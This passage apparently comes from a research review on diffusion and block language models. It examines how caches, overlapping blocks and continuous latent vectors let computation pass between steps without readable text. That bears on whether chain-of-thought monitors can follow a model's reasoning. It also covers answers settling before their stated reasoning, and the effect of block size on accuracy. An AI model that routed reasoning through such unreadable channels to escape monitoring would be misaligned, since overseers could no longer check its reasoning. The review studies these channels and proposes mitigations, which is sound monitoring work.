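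Sheffield and colleagues give a general rule that covers this case. If a model stores unreadable memories and reads them later, the longest chain of such memories determines its serial depth. They also describe how a model could use a cache to get around a rule that limits only how many bits it writes. One pass could write a few bits of text but store thousands more in the cache for later passes to use. So it matters what the cached vectors depend on, as well as how much text appears between passes.

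Developers can avoid a separate pass for storing each finished block without letting unreadable state reach the next one. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) presents Sigma, a block model that encodes each finished block during the first denoising step of the next. The two calculations share a pass, but the cache still comes from the finished tokens alone.

### The same argument for looped transformers

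Sheffield and colleagues note that one proposed looped transformer shares its KV cache between layers at different depths, and they think its serial depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. They cite MBaert's September 2026 LessWrong post, "Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability".

Sharing a cache can have this effect. Suppose a model runs ten layers four times for each token. If each round has its own cache, the first round for a new token can read only what the first round stored for earlier tokens, so a chain ends after 40 layers unless it goes through a written token. If the rounds share a cache, the first round for a new token can read what the fourth round stored for the previous one. The information moves back 30 layers and can pass through them again. Over 1,000 tokens, this allows a chain of about 30,000 layers, even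 though the model writes a token after every 40 layers.

In this looped model, the cache carries information from later layers back to earlier ones. In a block model with self-conditioning, the self-conditioning vectors do this within each block, so the cache would only need to carry the result into the next block. Both models still write readable text at every boundary, but information can also cross the boundary without passing through that text.

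### Starting a block before the last one is finished

A block isn't finished until its slowest token is settled. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* measured the effect of this for DiffusionGemma on HumanEval+, a set of coding problems. The steps taken after 80% of a block was settled made up 22% of all steps but produced only 10% of the tokens. The paper's method, B3, starts the next block during these steps.

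B3 starts the next block once even the least certain position in the current one is fairly settled, using a threshold based on the model's earlier behaviour. The two blocks then share each forward pass until the first is finished. With DiffusionGemma, the current block is typically 84% settled when the next one starts on HumanEval+, and 89.5% settled on GPQA-Diamond, which leaves about 41 and 27 of its 256 positions open, respectively.

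B3 requires no training. Over ten benchmarks, it made DiffusionGemma 11.5% faster, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. The largest loss was 3.4 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where repeated runs also showed a loss. Two LLaDA 2.1 models became 13.6% and 14.5% faster. Two other methods, FlowBlock and MBD-LMs, also overlap blocks, so fast decoding will probably develop partly in this direction.

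The paper says that the next block reads the current block's unfinished draft. It doesn't discuss self-conditioning, so what follows about DiffusionGemma is an inference. It assumes that each block keeps its vectors, as in ordinary decoding.

During a shared pass, the next block attends to activations that depend on the current block's self-conditioning vectors, so the next block's predictions and vectors depend on them too. When the current block is finished, B3 encodes it again from its tokens, so the cache contains no unreadable state. But the next block keeps the draft and vectors it formed before the current block's text was final.

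An unreadable path can cross from one block to the next if the two share even one denoising pass, and it can cross again at the next boundary. In the worst case, the path covers every denoising pass in the response. B3 produced about 25 tokens per pass on AIME problems, so a 6,400-token answer would take about 250 passes, nearly all of which could lie on one path. Some blocks finish before B3 starts the next one, and the path would end there.

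This route is useful for ordinary text prediction because the vectors still hold the model's predictions for unsettled positions, where the draft usually has random tokens. Most of the information passed to the next block this way is therefore probably predictions of the missing words.

Later denoising also leaves most of the early draft in place. On HumanEval+, DiffusionGemma eventually changed 2% of the tokens it had accepted in a block before the previous block was finished, compared with 0.3% in ordinary decoding.

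A small change to B3 should stop unreadable state from passing between blocks. When a block is finished, the sampler could set the next block's vectors to zero and keep only its draft tokens. The longest unreadable run would then again be about the number of passes in one block. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it might reduce output quality only slightly, since fine-tuning already includes inputs with zeroed vectors. A model that passes only tokens between steps would not need this reset, as long as someone logged the drafts.

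### Making text final more often

Arriola and Kuleshov (2026), in *Set Diffusion*, remove fixed blocks altogether. Their model can settle any set of positions at each step, although training gives it a preference for working from left to right. The version they tested works as follows:

1. The sampler chooses blank positions from a sliding window of up to 8, 16 or 32 tokens.
2. The network predicts all of them in one pass, and the sampler accepts some of the predictions.
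3. The accepted tokens go through the network once more, which adds their keys and values to the cache.
4. The window moves on, including any positions that are still blank.

For example, the model might settle positions 1, 2 and 5, then use them to predict positions 3, 4 and 6. Only tokens pass from one step to the next, and an accepted token never changes, so the longest unreadable run is one pass, as in an autoregressive model. This holds even if people see only finished text. A more general version of the method allows several denoising steps for each set of positions, and the run would then last that many passes.

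The method is also faster than ordinary block diffusion. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the version with the smallest window produced 60.4 tokens per second, against 55.4 for a block model with four-token blocks, and was more accurate. It was up to about 25% faster at filling in missing sentences. The autoregressive model was still faster on GSM8K, at 67.2 tokens per second, but both diffusion models ran at their maximum number of steps. However, the tested version can't revise tokens, so it lacks the extra computation that rewriting makes possible.

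*BlockGen* trains one network to write in blocks of several sizes, including blocks of one token, so the network can check its own drafts autoregressively. After a denoising pass proposes tokens for a whole block, a second pass scores how likely each token is given those to its left. The sampler replaces the least likely tokens with noise and continues.

The scoring pass affects the next draft only through the choice of which tokens to replace. For a 16-token block, that choice carries at most 16 bits, and anyone who logged the proposals and drafts could see it. Later blocks read the finished tokens through the cache. BlockGen therefore adds computation within a block without passing unreadable state to the next one. Caching makes it faster than whole-sequence diffusion, though the paper found that whole-sequence models produced more predictable text with the same total number of passes.

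### Blocks of continuous vectors

Sigma and another model, LaDiR, both denoise continuous vectors instead of tokens, but they treat the boundary differently.

Sigma represents each of the 32 positions in a block with 16 numbers. It refines these from random values over several steps, with self-conditioning, then converts the result to the most likely tokens. During denoising, the block's state consists of 512 numbers, or about 8,200 bits at 16 bits each, plus the self-conditioning vectors. The 32 tokens passed to the next block can hold only 544 bits. Sigma uses a separate set of token vectors for finished text, so the numbers it denoises never enter the cache.

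Any unreadable run in Sigma therefore ends with its block. These runs can also be short. After Yang and colleagues trained the model to use fewer steps, it generated about eight tokens per pass on mathematics and four on coding, so each block took about four to eight passes. Adding a form of speculative decoding made the model at least three times as fast as its autoregressive counterpart.

*LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder to turn each sentence of written reasoning into a block of vectors, and a language model to generate such blocks by denoising. The vectors in each finished block become part of the input for the next block. The model writes ordinary text only when it reaches the answer.

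The longest unreadable run therefore covers every block of reasoning. With 50 denoising steps per block, six sentences of reasoning could take 300 passes without producing any text. LaDiR is attractive because it is more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 5.2% better on average on coding benchmarks and more than 30 percentage points better on a number puzzle called Countdown.

LaDiR has a decoder that can turn a block of vectors back into a sentence, but it skips this step during use to save time. Running the decoder would help a monitor, though the sentences might leave out important information. In the second stage of training, Kang and colleagues adjust the vectors directly to help the model reach the right answer. They also keep an objective that ties the vectors to encoded sentences, but nothing guarantees that the decoder recovers everything the model uses. A stricter approach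 would decode each block, encode the resulting sentence again and discard the original vectors. Only text would then pass between blocks, but the model would be slower and perhaps less accurate.

The next table applies the same count to all these designs, assuming that continuous vectors are unreadable. The run lengths are inferences from how each design works, and none of the papers on the individual designs reports them.

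| Design | What crosses the boundary | Longest run if people read every token draft | Longest run if they read only finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | Finished tokens | T | T |
| DiffusionGemma, last-step cache | Vectors and finished tokens | K × (T − 1) + 1 | K × (T − 1) + 1 |
| DiffusionGemma with B3 | Draft tokens and vectors | Nearly all passes | Nearly all passes |
| Set Diffusion, sliding window | Finished tokens | 1 | 1 |
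| BlockGen | Finished tokens | 1 | T, or up to 2T with scoring |
| Sigma | Finished tokens | T | T |
| LaDiR | Vectors | K × T | K × T |

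## In what order is a block worked out, and does the finished text show it?

DiffusionGemma tends to settle a block in a loosely left-to-right order, usually many tokens per pass. The finished text doesn't show this order or the revisions made along the way. The model sometimes changes an answer after drafting the reasoning printed below it, or relies on a number that it later removes. On easy problems, it often settles the answer before the reasoning that is supposed to support it.

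### Twenty digits in seven steps

Google DeepMind gave DiffusionGemma two short tasks that use the same rule, which takes two binary digits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the sequential task, the model starts with 0 1 and applies the rule to the last two digits to get the next one. In the parallel task, the prompt supplies 20 digits and the model applies the rule to each digit and the one to its left, so no digit of the answer depends on another.

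Each answer has 20 digits and 20 spaces, for a total of 40 tokens. DiffusionGemma took 4 denoising steps on the parallel task and 7 on the sequential one, where the digits settled roughly from left to right. An autoregressive model would need 40 passes for either task.

In the sequential task, each of the 18 digits after the starting pair depends on the two before it. The model finished in seven passes, and the last only confirmed the text, so at most six passes worked out the digits, an average of at least three per pass. One pass can work out several dependent digits because later layers can build on digits that earlier layers have worked out.

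The task also has a shortcut. The rule amounts to addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so the digits satisfy

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + xₙ₋₁ = (xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₋₂) + xₙ₋₁ = xₙ₋₂

The two copies of xₙ₋₁ cancel, so every digit equals the one three places earlier, whatever the starting pair. DiffusionGemma's answer is 0 1 1 repeated to the end of the line. A model that detects the pattern can copy it across all the remaining positions at once, so the example doesn't show how many dependent operations one pass can perform. One run of each task is also weak evidence that the difference between 7 and 4 steps is typical.

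Engels and colleagues report that DiffusionGemma could not predict more than one number ahead in the Collatz sequence, where each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by one. The sequence has no simple pattern for the model to copy. Tripling a number is harder than comparing two bits, so how far the model gets in one pass probably depends on the operation.

### Answers that change before the text is final

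Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to state the answer before the reasoning. An autoregressive model without a thinking mode would have to choose the answer before writing any of the working. DiffusionGemma could draft both together:

1. At step 3, the model was torn between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. The leading two-digit candidate was 12.
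2. At step 4, it favoured 9, with moderate confidence.
3. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning below, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with high confidence.

The squares strictly between the two limits run from 21² to 28², so 8 is correct. The earlier answer of 9 would be right if 400 itself counted.

Google DeepMind found the same behaviour on an arithmetic problem whose answer is −25, with thinking mode off. Standard Gemma 4 opened with −1, worked through the steps to −25 and then added a correction. DiffusionGemma's drafts went from −1 to −15 to −25 in five steps. On a puzzle about a frog that can never cross a pond, its drafts changed from "Yes" to "No", while Gemma began with "Yes" and then contradicted itself. DiffusionGemma's finished answers are better, but unlike Gemma's, they don't show that the model first made a mistake.

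The correction doesn't always happen. Engels and colleagues sometimes saw the model finalize an early answer before the reasoning had settled. This was common when a new answer would have had a different number of tokens, because changing it would have moved every later word. They suggest that the model can correct itself only if the answer stays uncertain until the reasoning is done.

Other parts of a response can settle out of order too. When DiffusionGemma was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after one pass that everything beyond position 55 would be padding, although most of the words were still uncertain. The finished response was 50 tokens long. When writing code, the model tends to fill in the function's name and main logic before the variables and comments that appear above that logic.

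### A number that disappears

In those examples, the finished text contains the reasoning that supports the final answer, even if it doesn't show the order in which that reasoning was worked out. Engels and colleagues also found a case in which an intermediate result is missing from the text. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, where each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In an invented example, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 would become 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold.

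The model needs the 3 to calculate 5 and 8, but must print "Gold" in its place. When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first and replaced it with "Gold" only after the later terms had stopped changing. Sometimes it failed because "Gold" still ranked second or third for that position. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model from 2025, could not do the task without a chain of thought.

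Here a reader can infer the missing digit from the prompt, so little is lost. The example matters because a draft token apparently contributed to the reasoning but does not appear in the finished text. The evidence for this is the order of events in the drafts. A stricter test would prevent the model from drafting the 3 and check whether the later terms went wrong.

These are all individual cases that researchers went looking for. Engels and colleagues list as open questions how often such behaviour occurs and what triggers it.

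### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

The researchers behind the August replication took a more systematic approach. They used four kinds of problem: trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and chains in which the model computes a result and then transforms it. For each problem they measured:

- **Difficulty.** Three language models rated the problem after seeing only the question and the correct answer.
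- **Settling time.** This is the denoising step after which the answer's tokens stop changing, taking the median of five runs.
- **Dependence on the reasoning.** The researchers replaced a share of the reasoning tokens with random ones, held them in place at every step, and recorded how often the answer changed. For comparison, they held the model's own reasoning in place instead, since fixing tokens could affect the answer by itself.

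The answer tended to settle early for easy problems and late for harder ones. Scrambling the reasoning seldom changed the answer on easy problems, but did so more often on harder ones.

They then tracked the model's uncertainty about the answer and about the reasoning during denoising. When the answer didn't depend much on the reasoning, it became certain before the reasoning did, so the model had probably reached it some other way and written the reasoning to go with it. Answers that did depend on the reasoning stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled.

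This suggests that DiffusionGemma relies most on its written reasoning when problems are hard. But a model usually has lower confidence in its answers to hard problems, so any disturbance might change them more easily. Scrambling an equally long passage of irrelevant text would help show whether the answers depend on the reasoning or are just easier to change.

### How often models settle the answer first

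In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how often three masked models (LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B) settled the answer before the reasoning. They counted a response as answer-first if the answer became permanent before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it did. The models usually had 512 blanks to fill and filled one per step, in any order.

On 1,069 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, 15.9% of responses were answer-first when the prompt only allowed reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step", which is meant to make a model reason before answering, raised this to 24.5%, perhaps because a longer explanation left more to fill in after the answer.

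On the competition problems in MATH-500, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first. The answer typically became permanent 23% of the way through generation, and the median reasoning token at 50%. The result depended on the model and the number of positions available. The two LLaDA models filled in 77% to 84% of their reasoning after the answer with 256 or 512 positions, but only 2% to 6% with 1,024. Dream filled in 2% or less of its reasoning after the answer at every length.

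Yeom and colleagues also tested whether answering early causes mistakes. They turned GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems, reserved one position for the answer, and stopped the sampler from filling it until about halfway through. In a comparison run, they delayed a reasoning token that would have settled at about the same time as the answer. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy than delaying the reasoning token, by 2.5 percentage points for LLaDA-8B, 2.2 for LLaDA-1.5 and 13.9 for Dream. All three models chose the answer very early in this format, including Dream, which seldom did so on MATH-500, so the layout of a response can change the order in which a model works it out.

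These percentages don't carry over directly to DiffusionGemma, which can still revise an answer that settles early. Blocks also limit how far the order can be reversed. If the reasoning is in one block and the answer in the next, the reasoning is final before the model starts drafting the answer, although one answer may already be more likely than others.

### Why harder answers can settle later

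A sampler that fills in the most certain tokens first can leave a difficult answer until later without being instructed to. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with problems in which three or four numbers are hidden in a long passage and the model has to give the result of a formula. The model was prompted to print the answer first, and LLaDA ran for 256 steps.

| Formula | Step at which the answer was complete, most certain first | Step when forced to go left to right |
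|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10 | 10 |
| X + Y − Z | 13 | 10 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63 | 12 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203 | 13 |

This flexibility helped when the answer had to come before the reasoning. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 69.0% with reasoning first to 57.3% with the answer first, while that of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, fell from 91.8% to 29.4%.

However, a model can answer late without having reasoned well. LLaDA solved only one of the 109 problems with the hardest formula, so the long delay mostly reflects continuing uncertainty. The third formula gives better evidence of reasoning. Accuracy there kept rising after the model had found the hidden numbers, which suggests that it used the extra steps for the calculation.

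Yu and colleagues' explanation works only if the model assigns low confidence to answers it hasn't yet worked out. Yeom and colleagues' results show that this condition often fails on competition mathematics. On those problems, LLaDA-8B settled most answers early and became more accurate when the sampler had to stay near the leftmost blank.

In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found that DiffusionGemma's certainty predicted whether its answers were right on GSM8K, but not on questions of factual recall. They sorted the GSM8K responses by how certain the model was when the sampler accepted their tokens. The most certain third were all correct, compared with 62% of the least certain third.

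### A loose left-to-right habit

In the same study, Asaria and colleagues recorded the order in which DiffusionGemma accepted tokens in 600 responses, from five runs of 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task. They measured the order with a rank correlation that compares every pair of tokens. A score of 1 means the token on the left was always accepted first, and 0 means position made no difference.

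| Task | Order correlation | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON, a structured data format | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma tends to settle tokens from left to right on most tasks, but not on JSON, where the required format fixes many tokens in advance. The tendency is stronger over longer distances. For the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.59 between groups of 4 tokens and 0.91 between groups of 64. The beginning of a solution usually settles before the end, but the order within a sentence is much less regular.

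Tokens accepted in the same step have no measurable order, and Asaria and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disorder to these ties, but ties can't account for all of it. If 28% of pairs were tied and every other pair was accepted from left to right, the correlation would be √(1 − 0.28), or about 0.85. The measured correlation for mathematics was 0.51, so the model must have accepted a fair number of tokens before others to their left.

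The study counted only the first time the sampler accepted each position. Positions lost their accepted status 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 responses had no such reversals. The count also misses some revisions, because the sampler redraws every accepted token at each step and a position could change from 9 to 8 while remaining accepted. In the squares example, the time of first acceptance might therefore mark the answer as settled while the model still favoured 9.

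Padding can distort the measurement even more. DiffusionGemma settles the padding at the end of each block first, as in the photosynthesis example. With the padding included, the correlation was about −0.9, which would wrongly suggest that the model writes backwards, so Asaria and colleagues left these positions out.

The August replication compared science questions, poems and a task that asked for the reasoning in reverse order. The order in which tokens settled partly followed the logic of the task, but tokens further left tended to settle earlier. DiffusionGemma can therefore work in another direction when a task calls for it, though less readily than its architecture allows.

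### Where the habit comes from

Left-to-right writing is common in other diffusion models too. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, calculated how often a sampler that picks the most certain token fills the leftmost blank. It did so 92% of the time for Dream and 73% for LLaDA, though LLaDA's figure is partly due to the test, which made it write in blocks. When the sampler chose positions at random, accuracy on mathematics collapsed.

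Li and colleagues trace the habit largely to training data. They divided texts into N segments and used an autoregressive model to measure how much easier each segment is to predict when the earlier ones are available:

sequential dependence = average over n = 2, …, N of [log p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) − log p(sₙ | x)]

Here x is the prompt and sₙ is the nth segment. A score near zero would mean the segments could be written independently. Scores were high for FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and for OpenR1-Math, a set of long mathematical solutions. In the solutions, later steps depended even more on what came before. Further training on such solutions raised LLaDA's share of leftmost choices from 0.73 to 0.81 and Dream's from 0.92 to 0.93.

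A high score doesn't prove that one step of reasoning depends on another, because earlier text also helps predict names, notation and style. Some of the order may come from the problems themselves, since a model can't use a result before working it out, whatever its training data. In Dream and DiffusionGemma, some of the order may also come from the autoregressive models they were built from.

Li and colleagues also changed the training data. They fine-tuned models on about 103,000 examples, each containing several independent solutions followed by a summary, and had the sampler work on all the solutions at once. At four tokens per step, Dream scored 60.9% on GSM8K when trained this way and 46.5% when trained on the same solutions as ordinary sequential text. At one token per step, the scores were 83.6% and 78.0%. Some of the gain comes from having several attempts to choose from, since the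 new version scored only 75.4% at one token per step when it wrote a single solution. But the advantage was largest at the fastest setting, which gives developers a reason to train on less sequential text. Models trained that way would probably follow the order of their finished text less closely than DiffusionGemma does.

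## How does block size affect accuracy on reasoning tasks?

Larger blocks usually reduce accuracy on hard reasoning problems, especially when a model writes in blocks longer than those it trained on. Lengthening the blocks gradually during training prevents much of this drop. Accuracy falls partly because the sampler draws several tokens at once, and they can contradict each other. There is less evidence that it also falls because larger blocks leave the model too little sequential computation. Block size matters for monitoring because it determines how often reasoning has to pass through finished text.

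### Stretching the blocks of a trained model

The simplest experiment keeps a model's weights fixed and changes only the size of the blocks it generates. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* reports this test for DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind trained on blocks of 256 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
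| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4 | 95.8 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| AIME 2026 (harder competition mathematics) | 73.3 | 73.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 93.9 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 94.5 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 81.7 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder coding) | 71.1 | 70.5 | 68.1 | 62.0 |
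| Average | 85.3 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| Tokens per pass | 16.9 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 33.4 |

Halving the block from 256 tokens does not lower average accuracy, but lengthening it does. Most of the drop at 384 tokens comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. DiffusionGemma solved 22 of them with 256-token blocks and 13 with either longer size. Without AIME, the averages from the shortest block to the longest are 87.0, 86.3, 85.5 and 83.2. The AIME score at 256 tokens also ranged from 53% to 73% depending on how readily the sampler accepted tokens, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Some loss is likely, though, since scores on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench also fell by about eight points at 512 tokens. Scores on school mathematics hardly changed.

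LLaDA 2.1 mini, which uses 32-token blocks by default, shows the same pattern. It averaged 68.8% at 32 tokens and 68.6% at 64, but 66.0% at 96 and 59.1% at 128.

These tests don't show that large blocks are inherently worse, because both models were generating blocks longer than their usual size. To find out whether they are, researchers have to train models on larger blocks.

### Training on larger blocks

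In *DreamReasoner-8B*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the block size separately in training and in decoding. They trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter masked model on mathematical reasoning: one with 4-token blocks, one with 32-token blocks, and one with 4-token blocks first and 32-token blocks later, which they call a curriculum. They tested each version with both block sizes, using two decoding methods. In parallel decoding, the sampler accepted every token with a probability above 0.95. In one-at-a-time decoding, it filled in one token per pass, from left to right. Each cell below gives the parallel score first and the one-at-a-time score second.

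| Training blocks | Decoding blocks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 47.1 / 52.1 | 37.5 / 40.8 | 86.8 / 85.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 42.5 / 52.1 | 39.6 / 38.8 | 82.8 / 84.2 |
| 32 | 4 | 20.0 / 29.2 | 24.2 / 22.5 | 78.8 / 78.2 |
| 32 | 32 | 42.5 / 48.3 | 21.3 / 33.3 | 80.2 / 83.4 |
| 4, then 32 | 4 | 50.0 / 51.2 | 43.8 / 37.6 | 87.8 / 85.6 |
| 4, then 32 | 32 | 48.3 / 49.2 | 38.3 / 36.7 | 85.2 / 85.8 |

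Training directly on 32-token blocks produced a weaker model, even when it generated text in blocks of 4. The model trained only on blocks of 4 generalized much better to the block size it wasn't trained on. In parallel decoding, the model trained with the curriculum roughly matched or outperformed the block-4 model at both sizes.

Wu and colleagues used the same idea to train the full DreamReasoner-8B on about 4.8 million examples, starting with blocks of 4 and then mixing blocks of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Going from 4-token to 32-token blocks lowered its score from 73.8% to 68.3% on AIME 2024, from 65.0% to 63.3% on AIME 2025 and from 51.3% to 50.4% on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same size, scored 76.0%, 67.3% and 52.8%. The 30-billion-parameter version of SDAR fell further, from 73.4% to 47.1% on AIME 2024 and from 29.0% to 2.6% on LiveCodeBench, but this comparison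 overstates the curriculum's benefit because SDAR had not been trained on the larger block sizes.

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Block Diffusion Language Models in Complex Reasoning*. They trained two versions of their model, TDAR-8B, to write in blocks of 16 tokens, using the same number of training tokens for each. The version whose block size was increased gradually averaged 45.8% on six benchmarks, while the version that went straight to blocks of 16 averaged 39.1%.

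Lu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses for every 1,000 forward passes saved by increasing the block size. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.029 when going from 8 to 16 tokens and 0.133 when going from 16 to 32. These figures are probably fractions, so the losses would be 2.9 and 13.3 percentage points. The researchers chose blocks of 16 for this reason.

Each doubling of the block tends to save fewer passes than the last, so the accuracy lost per pass saved can rise even if every doubling loses the same amount of accuracy. The rise from 0.029 to 0.133 therefore doesn't mean that accuracy fell 4.6 times as fast. Lu and colleagues kept the block size at 4 for their 30-billion-parameter model because accuracy fell more steeply beyond that. They suggest that predicting several tokens together gets harder as models grow. But DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters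 and works with blocks of 256, so model size alone doesn't rule out large blocks.

### The best size depends on the task

An earlier experiment in *MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025) changed the block size while keeping the total number of passes at 256. LLaDA wrote responses of up to 512 tokens, either in four blocks of 128 tokens with 64 passes each or in a single block. The sampler therefore filled an average of two tokens per pass at both block sizes.

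| Total steps | MATH-500, blocks of 128 | MATH-500, one block | Countdown, blocks of 128 | Countdown, one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 5.5 | 14.8 |
| 128 | 36.2 | 22.6 | 18.8 | 33.6 |
| 256 | 39.4 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 38.7 |

Smaller blocks gave higher accuracy on competition mathematics, while a single block gave higher accuracy on Countdown, where the model uses arithmetic on three or four given numbers to reach a target. In a wider test on MATH-500, blocks of 16 to 128 tokens were the most accurate at moderate step counts.

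The order in which LLaDA fills in tokens probably explains part of the difference. With 512 open positions, it often fills in the answer to a MATH-500 problem before the reasoning, and smaller blocks prevent this when the answer falls in a later block. He et al. found that block size made little difference to Dream, which mostly fills in tokens from left to right anyway. They also suggest that, because Countdown solutions are short, splitting the response into blocks leaves fewer useful steps for the part that contains the solution.

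Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *Break the Block*, compared block sizes from 4 to 128 and also found that the best one varied between benchmarks. They trained LLaDA to write a marker at the end of each reasoning step and ended the block there, instead of choosing a size for each task. Fixed boundaries can split a calculation, as in one incorrect solution where "71 − 66" fell across two blocks.

Their training used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, encouraged the model to use at least ten blocks, and rewarded it when its average uncertainty fell from each block to the next. Accuracy on Countdown was 59.0%, compared with 39.5% for the same training method with fixed blocks of 32. The gains were smaller on GSM8K (from 78.9% to 80.8%) and MATH500 (from 34.2% to 37.4%). All these scores come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so they are probably somewhat too high.

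Where a block ends seems to matter more than how long it is. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the uncertainty reward with one for shorter blocks, the MATH500 score rose by only 0.2 points and one coding score fell, so shorter blocks alone don't explain the improvement. Their method doesn't produce long blocks either, since ten blocks in a 256-token response average about 26 tokens each.

Lu and colleagues vary the block size by stage. TDAR-8B generates its reasoning in blocks of 16 tokens, then receives a prompt to check for mistakes and finishes in blocks of 4. This raised its average accuracy from 45.8% to 49.5%. With the same prompt but blocks of 16 throughout, the model reached 48.0%, so most of the gain came from the prompt. Switching to smaller blocks added the other 1.5 points and required about 7% more passes.

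### When tokens drawn together disagree

Suppose a model has to complete "She flew to" with two words, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. "New" and "Los" each have a probability of one half at the first position, as do "York" and "Angeles" at the second. If the sampler draws both words in the same step, it draws them independently, so half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York".

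Always taking the most likely word doesn't solve the problem. If "New York" has a probability of 0.4, and "Los Angeles" and "Los Alamos" have 0.3 each, the most likely first word is "Los" and the most likely second word is "York".

Luxembourg, Permuter and Nachmani (2026), in *Plan for Speed*, measure the risk with what they call the entropy gap:

gap = H(X₁) + … + H(X_k) − H(X₁, …, X_k)

Here X₁ to X_k are the tokens the sampler draws together, and H is their entropy given the draft so far. In the first example, each word has one bit of entropy, and the pair also has one bit, so the gap is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. A gap of zero means the tokens are independent and the sampler can safely draw them together.

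The gap cannot exceed the sum of the separate entropies, so drawing tokens together is also safe if the model is almost certain of each one. This is why samplers such as DiffusionGemma's limit the total uncertainty of the tokens they accept in a step. It also helps explain a result from Wu and colleagues, who lowered the acceptance threshold for tokens with reliable neighbours. On AIME 2025, this raised the model's speed during reasoning from about 2.1 to 2.8 tokens per pass, with little loss of accuracy.

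Small errors add up over a long text. If a text had ten independent choices like the one between New York and Los Angeles, drawing both words of each name at once would get all ten right only about once in 1,000 attempts. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for masked diffusion. For languages in which each word depends only on the few before it, a fixed number of steps gives nearly ideal perplexity at any length. But for some languages with hidden structure, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the text, or more than half of the complete sequences will contain an error.

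The second result applies even to a network that predicts each token almost perfectly, so it concerns sampling rather than a lack of computation inside the network. It assumes that the sampler fills positions in random order and never revises a token. DiffusionGemma doesn't fill positions in random order, and it does revise tokens, so the result doesn't set a minimum number of steps for it. But the result does explain why good perplexity is weak evidence that a model can write a long proof in a few steps, since one wrong token can ruin the proof.

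### Separating sampling error from too little computation

The two explanations are hard to separate because too little computation can cause sampling errors. If a network has computed that an answer is 19, it gives both digits a probability near 1, and the sampler will almost always produce 19. If the network runs out of computation while 19 and 20 are both still likely, the sampler may combine their digits into 10 or 29.

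Changing the number of steps doesn't separate the effect of sequential computation from the effect of drawing tokens independently of one another. A masked model that fills C blanks in T steps draws an average of C/T tokens at a time, so extra steps give it more sequential computation and fewer simultaneous draws. Filling one token per pass has the same drawback, because it maximises the number of passes and removes independent draws.

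Luxembourg and colleagues come closest to isolating sampling error. Their sampler spreads out the tokens it fills together: in a block of eight, it fills positions 1 and 5, then 3 and 7, then the remaining four. They compared it with a sampler that first fills the positions where the model is most confident, using the same model, block size and number of passes. On GSM8K, with 32-token blocks and an average of five passes per block, LLaDA scored 65.7% with spacing and 38.7% without it. With one token per pass it scored 80.3%, so spacing recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost by filling several tokens per pass.

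The spaced sampler also fills fewer tokens in early steps and more in later ones, but that schedule didn't help the confidence-based sampler. The order of filling changes too, so the comparison isn't perfect. But both samplers use the same number of passes, so a shortage of passes can't explain the difference between them. The remaining third of the loss could come from either cause. These experiments don't isolate the effect of block size, because larger blocks also got fewer passes per token.

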